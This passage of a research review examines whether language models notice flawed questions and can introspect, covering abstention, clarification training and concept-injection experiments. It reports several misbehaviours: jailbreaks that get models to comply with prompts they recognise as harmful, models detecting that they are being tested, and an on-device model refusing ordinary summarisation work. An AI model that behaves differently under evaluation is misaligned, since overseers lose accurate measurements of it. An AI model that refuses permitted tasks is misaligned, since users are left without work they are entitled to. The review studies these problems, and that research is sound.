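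Models with reasoning switched on were 2 to 11% more accurate overall than the same models without it, but they still failed to challenge 26 to 42% of the false claims, and 37 to 70% of the strongest versions of those claims. A model that writes a one-sided report on request may be following instructions rather than overlooking the error, but the report would mislead readers either way.

These results measure something different from AbstentionBench, where training in reasoning made models worse, so the two don't necessarily conflict. Many AbstentionBench questions require a model to withhold judgement, whereas a false claim calls for a definite "no". Sathyanathan and colleagues found that reasoning models were less often neutral. When Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned, its accuracy on partly true claims fell from 18.5% to 5.0%, although it improved on true and false claims.

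The researchers also read 240 replies in which two open reasoning models supported a false claim. In 57% of these cases, the chain of thought showed some uncertainty, but the model endorsed the claim anyway. In 43%, the model presented evidence selectively or misrepresented it.

Small models on people's own devices can do much worse. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tested the model of about three billion weights that Apple offers to app developers on 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about things that don't exist. The model answered 69.1% of them and rated its confidence in those answers at 80 or more out of 100, compared with 7 to 26% for three other small models. Apple's model rated its answers at about 99 whether they were right or wrong, so the 69.1% reflects meaningless ratings as well as a failure to object. It declined only 0.7%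 of 150 answerable questions, so it was not simply cautious or careless in general.

### Training models to stop and ask

The easiest remedy is to tell a model that it may decline, and the hints in Ahn and colleagues' experiment did help. But instructions can also make a model decline questions it could have answered. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) added an example of an unanswerable question to the prompts of 13 models. The models then declined 272 answerable questions that they had answered before. Their earlier answers to those questions had scored 0.70 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.75 for the questions they continued to answer. The example therefore made the models decline more often without making them noticeably better at choosing which questions to decline.

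Madiraju had the smallest Gemma model label each question "answer", "ask" or "reject" before responding. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and it correctly rejected only 5% of contradictory questions, down from 30%. This result comes from one prompt on one small model, so other wordings may work better.

When Liu and colleagues' probe indicated that a problem was probably unsolvable, their software inserted a warning into the chain of thought and told the model to stop if anything was missing. The Llama model's rate of correct abstention rose from 17% to 61%, while its accuracy on solvable problems fell from 62% to 61%. The other four models' accuracy on these problems changed by between −2.5 and +0.7 points. As in the routers described earlier, the researchers' software acts on the information in the activations.

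A model can be trained to decide whether to diagnose a question or answer it. Ahn and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B to begin each reply with a marker that commits it to one or the other, using the model's own replies to the two kinds of prompt as training examples. Recognition of faulty questions rose from 10.8% to 67.8%, while accuracy on two ordinary tests fell by about a point or less. However, a version trained on GPT-4's replies diagnosed about 13% of the sound questions in one of those tests instead of answering them.

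With GRIL, a method that Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) present in *Pause or Fabricate?*, a model learns to ask for what is missing. They had noticed that models often write something like "we need to know" and soon afterwards "let us assume". GRIL uses reinforcement learning on conversations of up to four turns, and half of the problems lack a number. If the model asks for clarification, it gets the missing fact and earns

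reward for detection = r × 0.5ⁿ,

where r is a fixed amount and n is the number of turns it used before asking. It therefore earns the full amount for asking at once and a quarter of it after two failed attempts. Solving the completed problem earns a further reward, which counts for more. On problems with nothing missing, a needless request for clarification costs the model points, because otherwise it could learn to ask every time.

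After this training, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights noticed 90.8% of the incomplete problems, up from 4.6%, and solved 61.6% of them once it had the missing fact, up from 1.8%. There was little sign that it asked needlessly, since 96% of the problems it called incomplete were incomplete, in a test with equal numbers of both kinds. It also improved on complete school problems, from 52.0% to 69.7%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that learning to check for gaps encourages careful reasoning, but the gain might come from practice, because half of the training consisted of complete mathematics problems.

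In a slightly larger model, an instruction alone raised detection from 28.0% to 81.5%, compared with 88.0% after GRIL. In training and in the main tests, the missing item was usually a deleted number, and a program could supply the right one. Because real users may not know the missing fact, Qiu and colleagues also simulated users who gave replies such as "I don't know", to see whether the models would stop instead of making something up. Training raised the smaller model's success rate in this test from 62.5% to 86.7%, but hardly changed the larger one's, which was already 89.1%. Real users may also find a justified question annoying.

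### Harmful requests and tests

Some questions are clear and have an answer, but a chatbot may have good reason not to give it. An example is "How do I open my neighbour's lock without a key?" Post-training teaches chatbots to refuse requests like this, so they need some way to distinguish them from harmless ones. Lavi and colleagues cite earlier research which found that models encode refusal along a direction in their activations. Such a direction may represent the coming refusal more than the harm that prompted it. Ahn and colleagues describe research on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In that research, models could identify a harmful prompt when asked and still comply with it.

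Models also refuse harmless requests. Apple's on-device model declined to summarise 57 of 310 ordinary texts, such as emails and news stories. Pandey and colleagues compared it with three other models, which declined none. Apple's more permissive setting made almost no difference. The same model answered most questions with false premises, so a model that refuses readily isn't necessarily good at noticing flawed questions.

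Chatbots can also sometimes detect when a prompt is a test. Developers and outside testers have seen models write in their chains of thought that they seem to be in a test, and probes can distinguish some test prompts from ordinary conversations. A probe may be responding to superficial clues, such as lettered options or an unusually tidy scenario, but a model could use the same clues to recognize a test.

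Results on defective questions are harder to interpret if the model can tell it is being tested. A deck with 543 clubs looks like a test item, and a model that recognises it as one might look for the trick, or might do the sum because exam questions normally have answers. Researchers would have to put the same impossible figure in an ordinary task, such as checking a shop's stock list, to find out how the model treats real users.

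## Whether models can observe their own internal states

A chatbot given Problem 6 may write "I find this hard" because it learned from its training text that olympiad problems are hard, or because its activations contained a signal that it was likely to fail. Good calibration doesn't show which explanation is correct. Researchers have therefore looked for reports that a model could get right only by drawing on its own internal state.

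Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for evidence that a model can introspect. The task must require privileged access, so that nobody could work out the right report from the input text. It must also require a second-order representation of one of the model's own states.

To show why privileged access is not enough, they imagine a model whose activations get larger when someone tampers with them, and which contains a rule like this:

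if ‖h‖ > c, write "my activations were altered".

Here ‖h‖ is the overall size of a list of activations and c is a fixed threshold. Users can't see ‖h‖, so the rule gives the model privileged access, and its reports may be very reliable. But the rule only connects a quantity to a sentence, much like the car's fuel light. A model also uses its activations to classify a film review as favourable, which isn't usually called introspection.

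Singh and colleagues describe evidence that would help identify second-order representation, but they don't offer a decisive test, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes any state a representation. A state that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to several kinds of abnormality, and the model should use it, for example to hedge its answers. Researchers should also be able to separate the state from its usual cue. In the imagined model, they could enlarge the activations without tampering in any other way, or tamper without enlarging them, and see whether the model's report follows the enlargement or the tampering.

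### People and monkeys

People often fail to observe the causes of their own behaviour. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly favoured the one on the right. None mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly all denied it had mattered. Psychologists call such invented explanations confabulation. Nisbett and Wilson thought people in this situation give whatever reason seems plausible, which an onlooker could do just as well. Claude's account of carrying the 1 when it added 36 and 59 looks similar.

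People can also use outside cues to judge their own memory. Asher Koriat argued in 1997 that when people predict what they will remember, they rely on cues such as how familiar the material feels, rather than inspecting the stored memory. Familiarity is usually a good guide, though it misleads people about a name they have often heard but know little about. Claude 3.5 Haiku made the same kind of mistake when it credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he didn't write.

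Animals can't describe their states, so researchers study what they do when they are unsure. In 2001 Robert Hampton showed rhesus monkeys a picture to remember, and on some trials let them decline the memory test in return for a less attractive but certain reward. The monkeys did better on tests they had chosen to take than on tests they couldn't avoid, so they seemed to know whether they remembered the picture. The philosopher Peter Carruthers proposed a simpler explanation of such experiments, in which the animal has only first-order states, which are about the world rather than its own mind. On his account, a monkey with a faint memory of the picture has little inclination to take the test, so it chooses the certain reward without thinking about its memory.

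Carruthers's reading also fits a model that writes "I'm not sure" when a question activates little information. An experiment favours the second-order account only if it produces a result that the first-order account doesn't predict. According to Singh and colleagues, research on animals made progress only when evidence from behaviour and from the brain converged. That standard is demanding, but language models are easier to study than monkeys because researchers can record and change every activation.

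### Predicting one's own behaviour

In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues tested for privileged access by training models to predict properties of the answers they would give, such as whether a reply would start with a vowel. They report that the trained models predicted themselves better than other models with the same information could.

Binder and colleagues recognised that a model could do this by self-simulation, computing the reply it would give and then reading off the first letter. An outsider can't run the same computation, so this counts as privileged access, but it doesn't require the model to represent its own state. Similarly, a person asked whether they would accept a slice of cake can answer by imagining the offer. Self-simulation may be of little use for hard questions. A model that needs thousands of written steps to prove Problem 6 can't run the whole attempt in the forward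 pass that produces "I find this hard".

Singh and colleagues consider a 2025 experiment by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled positive result. Plunkett's team trained GPT-4o and its smaller version to choose things such as flats and refrigerators on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each person's preferences were random weights from −100 to 100 on five attributes, and the training examples showed only the person's choices. In a separate conversation, the models then had to say how heavily they weighted each attribute. Their reports correlated with the weights that drove the models' choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Models without this training couldn't guess the weights (the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about what people like can't explain the result.

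Plunkett's team then trained the models on examples of accurate reports. The correlations rose to about 0.75, and reports also improved for preferences the researchers had not instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o. This is better than Freedman and Toni found in smaller models. But as Plunkett and colleagues point out, training may have stored a fact such as "I care a lot about floor space" alongside the habit of choosing large flats. A model that retrieves such a fact isn't observing its decision as it makes it. A stored fact might be enough for a model to report "I am bad at long multiplications", but the model couldn't use it to detect that a particular multiplication was going wrong.

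### Reporting the temperature

In 2025, Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan proposed a less demanding definition of introspection, under which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the description. In their example, a model writes a short sentence about elephants and then judges whether its sampling temperature is high or low. A correct judgement counts as introspection because the temperature affects which words the software picks, and those words affect the judgement.

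Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too broad. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He can correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but anyone could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues would count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. Under their definition, introspection can still make mistakes, and an outsider might still be able to learn the same thing by using more computation.

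They repeated the elephant test with two GPT and two Gemini models, at temperatures from 0 to 2, and asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one or just a sentence. Whatever the actual setting, the models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence. In a second experiment, the models judged one another's sentences as well as their own. Their judgements were no better than chance, even for their own sentences.

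A language model can register its temperature only indirectly, because the software applies this setting after the network has produced its probabilities. At high temperatures, the software more often picks tokens to which the model gave a low probability, and the model's own activations are a better guide to those probabilities than another model's are. A model that used this information would have had an advantage with its own sentences. The four models evidently didn't use it, at least for single sentences.

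### Labels that the words give away

In another kind of test, researchers derive labels from a model's activations and ask the model to predict them. Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) used short sentences describing actions, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or hate her. They trained a probe on the activations to separate acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, and labelled each sentence according to which side of the probe's boundary its activations fell on. The model saw some labelled sentences and had to label new ones. It did well, which Ji-An and colleagues took as evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

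The model could also have succeeded by noticing that one label went with kind actions. Singh and colleagues removed this clue by shuffling the moral labels before training the probe. The probe still found a direction in the activations, but the direction had no obvious meaning. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 models fell almost to the level they would have reached by always choosing the more common label. This result alone is inconclusive, since learning an arbitrary direction from a few hundred examples may be difficult even for a system that can observe it.

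Singh and colleagues' other check is more damaging. Ji-An and colleagues had also used labels based on the direction along which the activations varied most, which required no trained probe. Singh and colleagues predicted these labels with a simple classifier that received only the word embeddings, before any layer had processed them. The classifier matched or beat the language models. Since the labels can be predicted from the words alone, a model's success at predicting them can't show that it observed its own activations.

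The same objection applies to a 2026 study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who created conflicts between what a model had learned and what its prompt claimed, for example that the capital of France is Rome. They measured how strongly each answer showed up in the model's activations, sorted these strengths into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group. Models were right 42 to 54% of the time. Singh and colleagues gave their classifier only two names from each false claim, such as "France" and "Rome", but it was right 48 to 57% of the time and did slightly better than the models in every comparison. They suspect that it picked up on how common the names are.

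### Injected concepts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic avoided this problem by changing the activations directly. To get a direction for a word such as "bread", he recorded the activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the result v to the model's activations,

h′ = h + αv,

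where α sets the strength. The prompt told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on some trials, and asked what it detected. Nothing in the text reveals whether a trial is real or what the word is, so a correct answer requires privileged access.

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model said it noticed a thought before mentioning the word, then named the word correctly and stayed coherent. Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 performed best, with Opus 4.1 succeeding in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's released chatbots claimed to notice one. When the injection was too weak, Opus 4.1 usually reported nothing. When it was too strong, the concept dominated its response, and the model made claims such as "I find poetry as a living breath". Sometimes the model denied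 noticing anything but still revealed the concept, as when it added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

Lindsey requires the model to notice an injected thought before naming it. If an injection pushes a model towards the word "love" and researchers ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" because the question calls for that reply, then write "love" because of the injection. Lindsey doesn't count this as awareness. He argues that to answer "yes" when asked whether it has an unexpected thought, the model must have registered something about its own state. Injections didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so they weren't just pushing it towards "yes". Lindsey acknowledges that he has not directly demonstrated a second-order representation, meaning a representation of the model's own internal state.

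Singh and colleagues reply that in Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "something unusual is going on" are true on exactly the same trials. They added a condition they call "gaslight", in which they leave the activations alone but start the prompt with a line such as "You are obsessed with sushi." They couldn't change the activations of the Claude models Lindsey used, so they used open models.

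When the only possible answers were "injected thought" and "nothing", some of these models reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and some detections. But they often classified gaslight trials as injections. Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought in 10.9% of real injections and 48.5% of gaslight trials. That is a fairly reasonable answer from a model that has no other way to say that something is odd, so the researchers also ran a version with a third answer, "prompt manipulation". With one wording of the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

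| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Put an obsession in the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Llama evidently responded to the injections, since it said "nothing" much less often, but it was almost as likely to attribute the effect to the prompt as to an injection. This supports Singh and colleagues' claim that such reports reflect a general sensitivity to anything irregular. But if so, Llama should also have responded strongly to a prompt that demands constant talk of sushi, and in this version it mostly called those trials normal. With another wording, it chose "injected thought" too often.

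The experiment may also be weak evidence about Claude. Singh and colleagues chose the settings at which each model did best, and with the other wording, Llama did best when they injected the concept at layer 2 of about 80. An injection that early in the network is rather like a change to the words, so it would be hard to distinguish from a manipulated prompt. Opus 4.1 did best with injections about two thirds of the way through. It could also repeat a sentence word for word while naming a concept that Lindsey had injected over that sentence, so it didn't simply mistake the injection for text.

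A threshold on the size of the activations can't explain Lindsey's results either. Random directions had to be much larger than concept directions before Opus 4.1 detected any, and even then it detected only 9 in 100. The model seems to respond to a meaningful concept that doesn't fit the context. That could still be a first-order process, like the one that makes a reader stop at the word "bread" in a paragraph about tax law.

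Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald raised another doubt in 2026. According to Singh and colleagues, they found that models detect that something is wrong but can't reliably identify the injected concept, and often guess a common word. In Lindsey's successful trials, the models did name the right word, but once a model has said that it notices a thought about something, the injection itself pushes it towards that word, as in his example of "love". The evidence for awareness is therefore mostly that the model says "yes" when asked whether it notices an injected thought.

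Lindsey also tested whether models use their earlier states without being asked to introspect. He put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident, but when he had injected the concept of bread into the activations before that reply, it said the word was intentional. Its answer therefore depends on what the activations contained earlier, not just on the visible text. However, the model could give the same answers by checking only whether "bread" fits the context, because the injection makes it fit.

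Post-training seems to matter for detecting injections. Lindsey found that models fresh from pretraining raised so many false alarms that they showed no net ability to do it. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) cites a study by Uzay Macar and colleagues in which the ability could emerge from training on unrelated data about which responses people prefer. Singh and colleagues think the question ultimately requires evidence about the mechanism, and they welcome Macar's work as a step towards it.

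A user who asks about Problem 6 won't warn the model that someone may have tampered with it. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injecting a concept raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested awareness of that concept.

### Changing a state without knowing which

In human neurofeedback, a person lies in a brain scanner and tries to make a circle on a screen bigger. The size of the circle depends on some pattern in their brain activity, but nobody tells them which. People can learn to do this by trial and error. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a similar task. A model had to write the same sentence 50 times and received a score from 0 to 100 each time. The score came from a probe that measured a property, such as positive sentiment, in the model's activations.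 Since the text never changed and the prompt didn't explain the score, nobody could tell from the conversation what the model was supposed to change.

An experiment by Aoki and colleagues corrects a weakness in one by Ji-An and colleagues, in which models seemed to control their activations but could do so by writing a kinder sentence. Aoki and colleagues rewarded high readings in some sessions and low readings in others, then compared the final readings. They also asked the model whether the sentence was positive. They made 120 comparisons, using four Llama and Qwen models, three sets of sentences, five layers and two measures. In 45 of the comparisons, the difference was statistically significant and in the right direction, but it was always small. With sentiment, the readings rose however the researchers scored them, even at random.

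Twenty-four of the 45 significant results came from the sentiment task and may have a simpler cause. If a sentence starts out slightly positive, a model rewarded for positive readings receives high scores, and those scores may themselves make its activations more positive. The study therefore gives little reason to think that these models can find and adjust a hidden state, though Aoki and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show they can't. Lindsey found that Claude models could strengthen the representation of "aquariums" while writing an unrelated sentence when prompted to think about aquariums. These models can evidently change their activations somewhat while the text stays fixed, but Aoki's models had to discover the target themselves.

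### Training models to report on themselves

Pretraining never shows a model its own activations, so there is little reason to expect accurate reports of them without further training. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) provided that training in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. In one task, they ran a model on "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed from France to Italy. They trained models to predict the outcome. In another task, a multiple-choice question came with a line such as "Hint: B", and the models had to predict what the answer would be without the hint.

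| Model that explains Qwen3-8B | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The figures are the share of predictions that were entirely correct. Training clearly turned useless reports into useful ones, and the model explained itself better than a different model with the same training did. Because training changes the weights, the trained Qwen was explaining a frozen copy of itself from before the training.

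Singh and colleagues think such an advantage follows from the models' design. When Li and colleagues pass a list of activations to the explaining model, a model of the same kind can already process it, whereas a different model first has to learn to interpret it. Another of Li and colleagues' results supports this. When they trained models to describe what individual features of Llama 3.1 8B responded to, the older Llama 3 8B did about as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself (77.0 points against 76.2), while a much larger Llama with 70 billion weights did worse. Similarity to the model being explained mattered more than being the same model or having greater general ability. The hint task involves no transfer of activations, but Qwen could still have an advantage there through self-simulation, because it can work out what it would answer without the hint.

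Geiping trained models to report on internal states as they occur. He compares this to proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. He distinguishes it from introspection because an arm has a position whether or not its owner reports it, and others can check the report. His main example is mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer sends a token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. A model might be asked which expert ranked highest in layer 17 for the word "cat". Training changes the weights, so stored answers soon become outdated, and a model trained on them can only learn to guess them from context. Geiping therefore read the correct answer from the same forward pass in which he trained the report.

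A model with eight billion weights and 32 experts per layer learned to identify the right expert 70.5% of the time, compared with 3.1% for random guessing and 19.0% for a table of the most common expert for each word. Its reports of entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, were right 53.8% of the time, compared with 21.8% for a similar table. The model hardly learned to make some reports, such as the layer after which its prediction for the next token stopped changing (42.1%, compared with 40.2% for the table).

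The table ignores context, so a second language model trained to predict the routing from the whole text would be a harder baseline to beat. A stricter test is to keep the text the same while the internal state changes. This happens naturally when two experts are almost tied, because rounding differences that depend on how the software groups its calculations can change which expert is chosen. Geiping's model could still name one of the two candidates, but it was effectively guessing which one had been chosen. When he forced changes in the routing, models that had trained on their own conversations usually did better than chance, though not when he replaced the top expert with a random one. The reports therefore depend partly on the internal state, but they are too coarse to reflect small changes in it.

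### Entropy and difficulty

Of all these trained reports, the one about entropy comes closest to "I find this hard". If the possible next tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

Suppose a model asked whether 91 is prime gives "No" a probability of 0.7, "Yes" 0.2 and a third token 0.1. The entropy is about 1.16 bits. If it gave "Yes" 0.99 and "No" 0.01, the entropy would be only 0.08 bits, but the model would almost certainly answer wrongly, since 91 is 7 × 13. An accurate report of this low entropy would mislead anyone who took it to mean the question was easy for the model.

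A model can have high entropy on an easy question. Asked to name any animal, it may spread its probability over dozens of tokens, though almost any of them would lead to a correct answer. For a reasoning model, the first token of the chain of thought may be nearly certain whatever the question is, while success depends on much later steps. Entropy is most informative when the answer is a single token and the model's probabilities are well calibrated, as they were for some multiple-choice questions before post-training.

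So a model trained to report its entropy would know about a state that is sometimes related to difficulty. To know that a question is hard, it would also have to know when its uncertainty predicts failure. Developers could instead train it to report its success rate, as calibration training does, but an outsider could check those reports against its answers and perhaps learn to make them equally well. The trained reports also had little effect on behaviour in Geiping's tests, where the models' honesty and truthfulness stayed broadly the same. A model that reported high entropy and then used that information to check its work would be closer to the pupil who realises that she is struggling.

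### Self-knowledge by inference

All these tests are meant to detect something like an inner sense, which some philosophers think people don't have either. Carruthers argues that people know their own minds by interpreting their own behaviour, feelings and circumstances, much as they interpret other people. In the philosopher Alex Byrne's account, someone who wants to know whether they believe it will rain considers whether it will rain, rather than looking inward. In both accounts, people can have self-knowledge without a mechanism that inspects their mental states.

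On this view, a model can legitimately say "I find this hard" after considering the question, and the shoppers went wrong because they drew a bad inference, not because they failed to introspect. Singh and colleagues accept that this kind of self-knowledge is easier to have. They criticize claims that models can inspect their own activations, as a phrase like "introspective awareness" suggests.

On the inferential view, the imagined large model underestimates its chances on Problem 6 because it infers them from what people say about the problem. A record of its own results on similar problems would be better evidence. Giving models such evidence can help, as it did for Claude Sonnet 3.5 in the contract experiment.

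Song and colleagues' practical argument still applies. If a model infers its chances of success from evidence that anyone could have, a separate program with the same evidence could give the user the same warning, so the model's saying "I find this hard" would add nothing. Its report would be more informative if it could also draw on its activations, where researchers have used probes to find information about failure that word counts don't capture.
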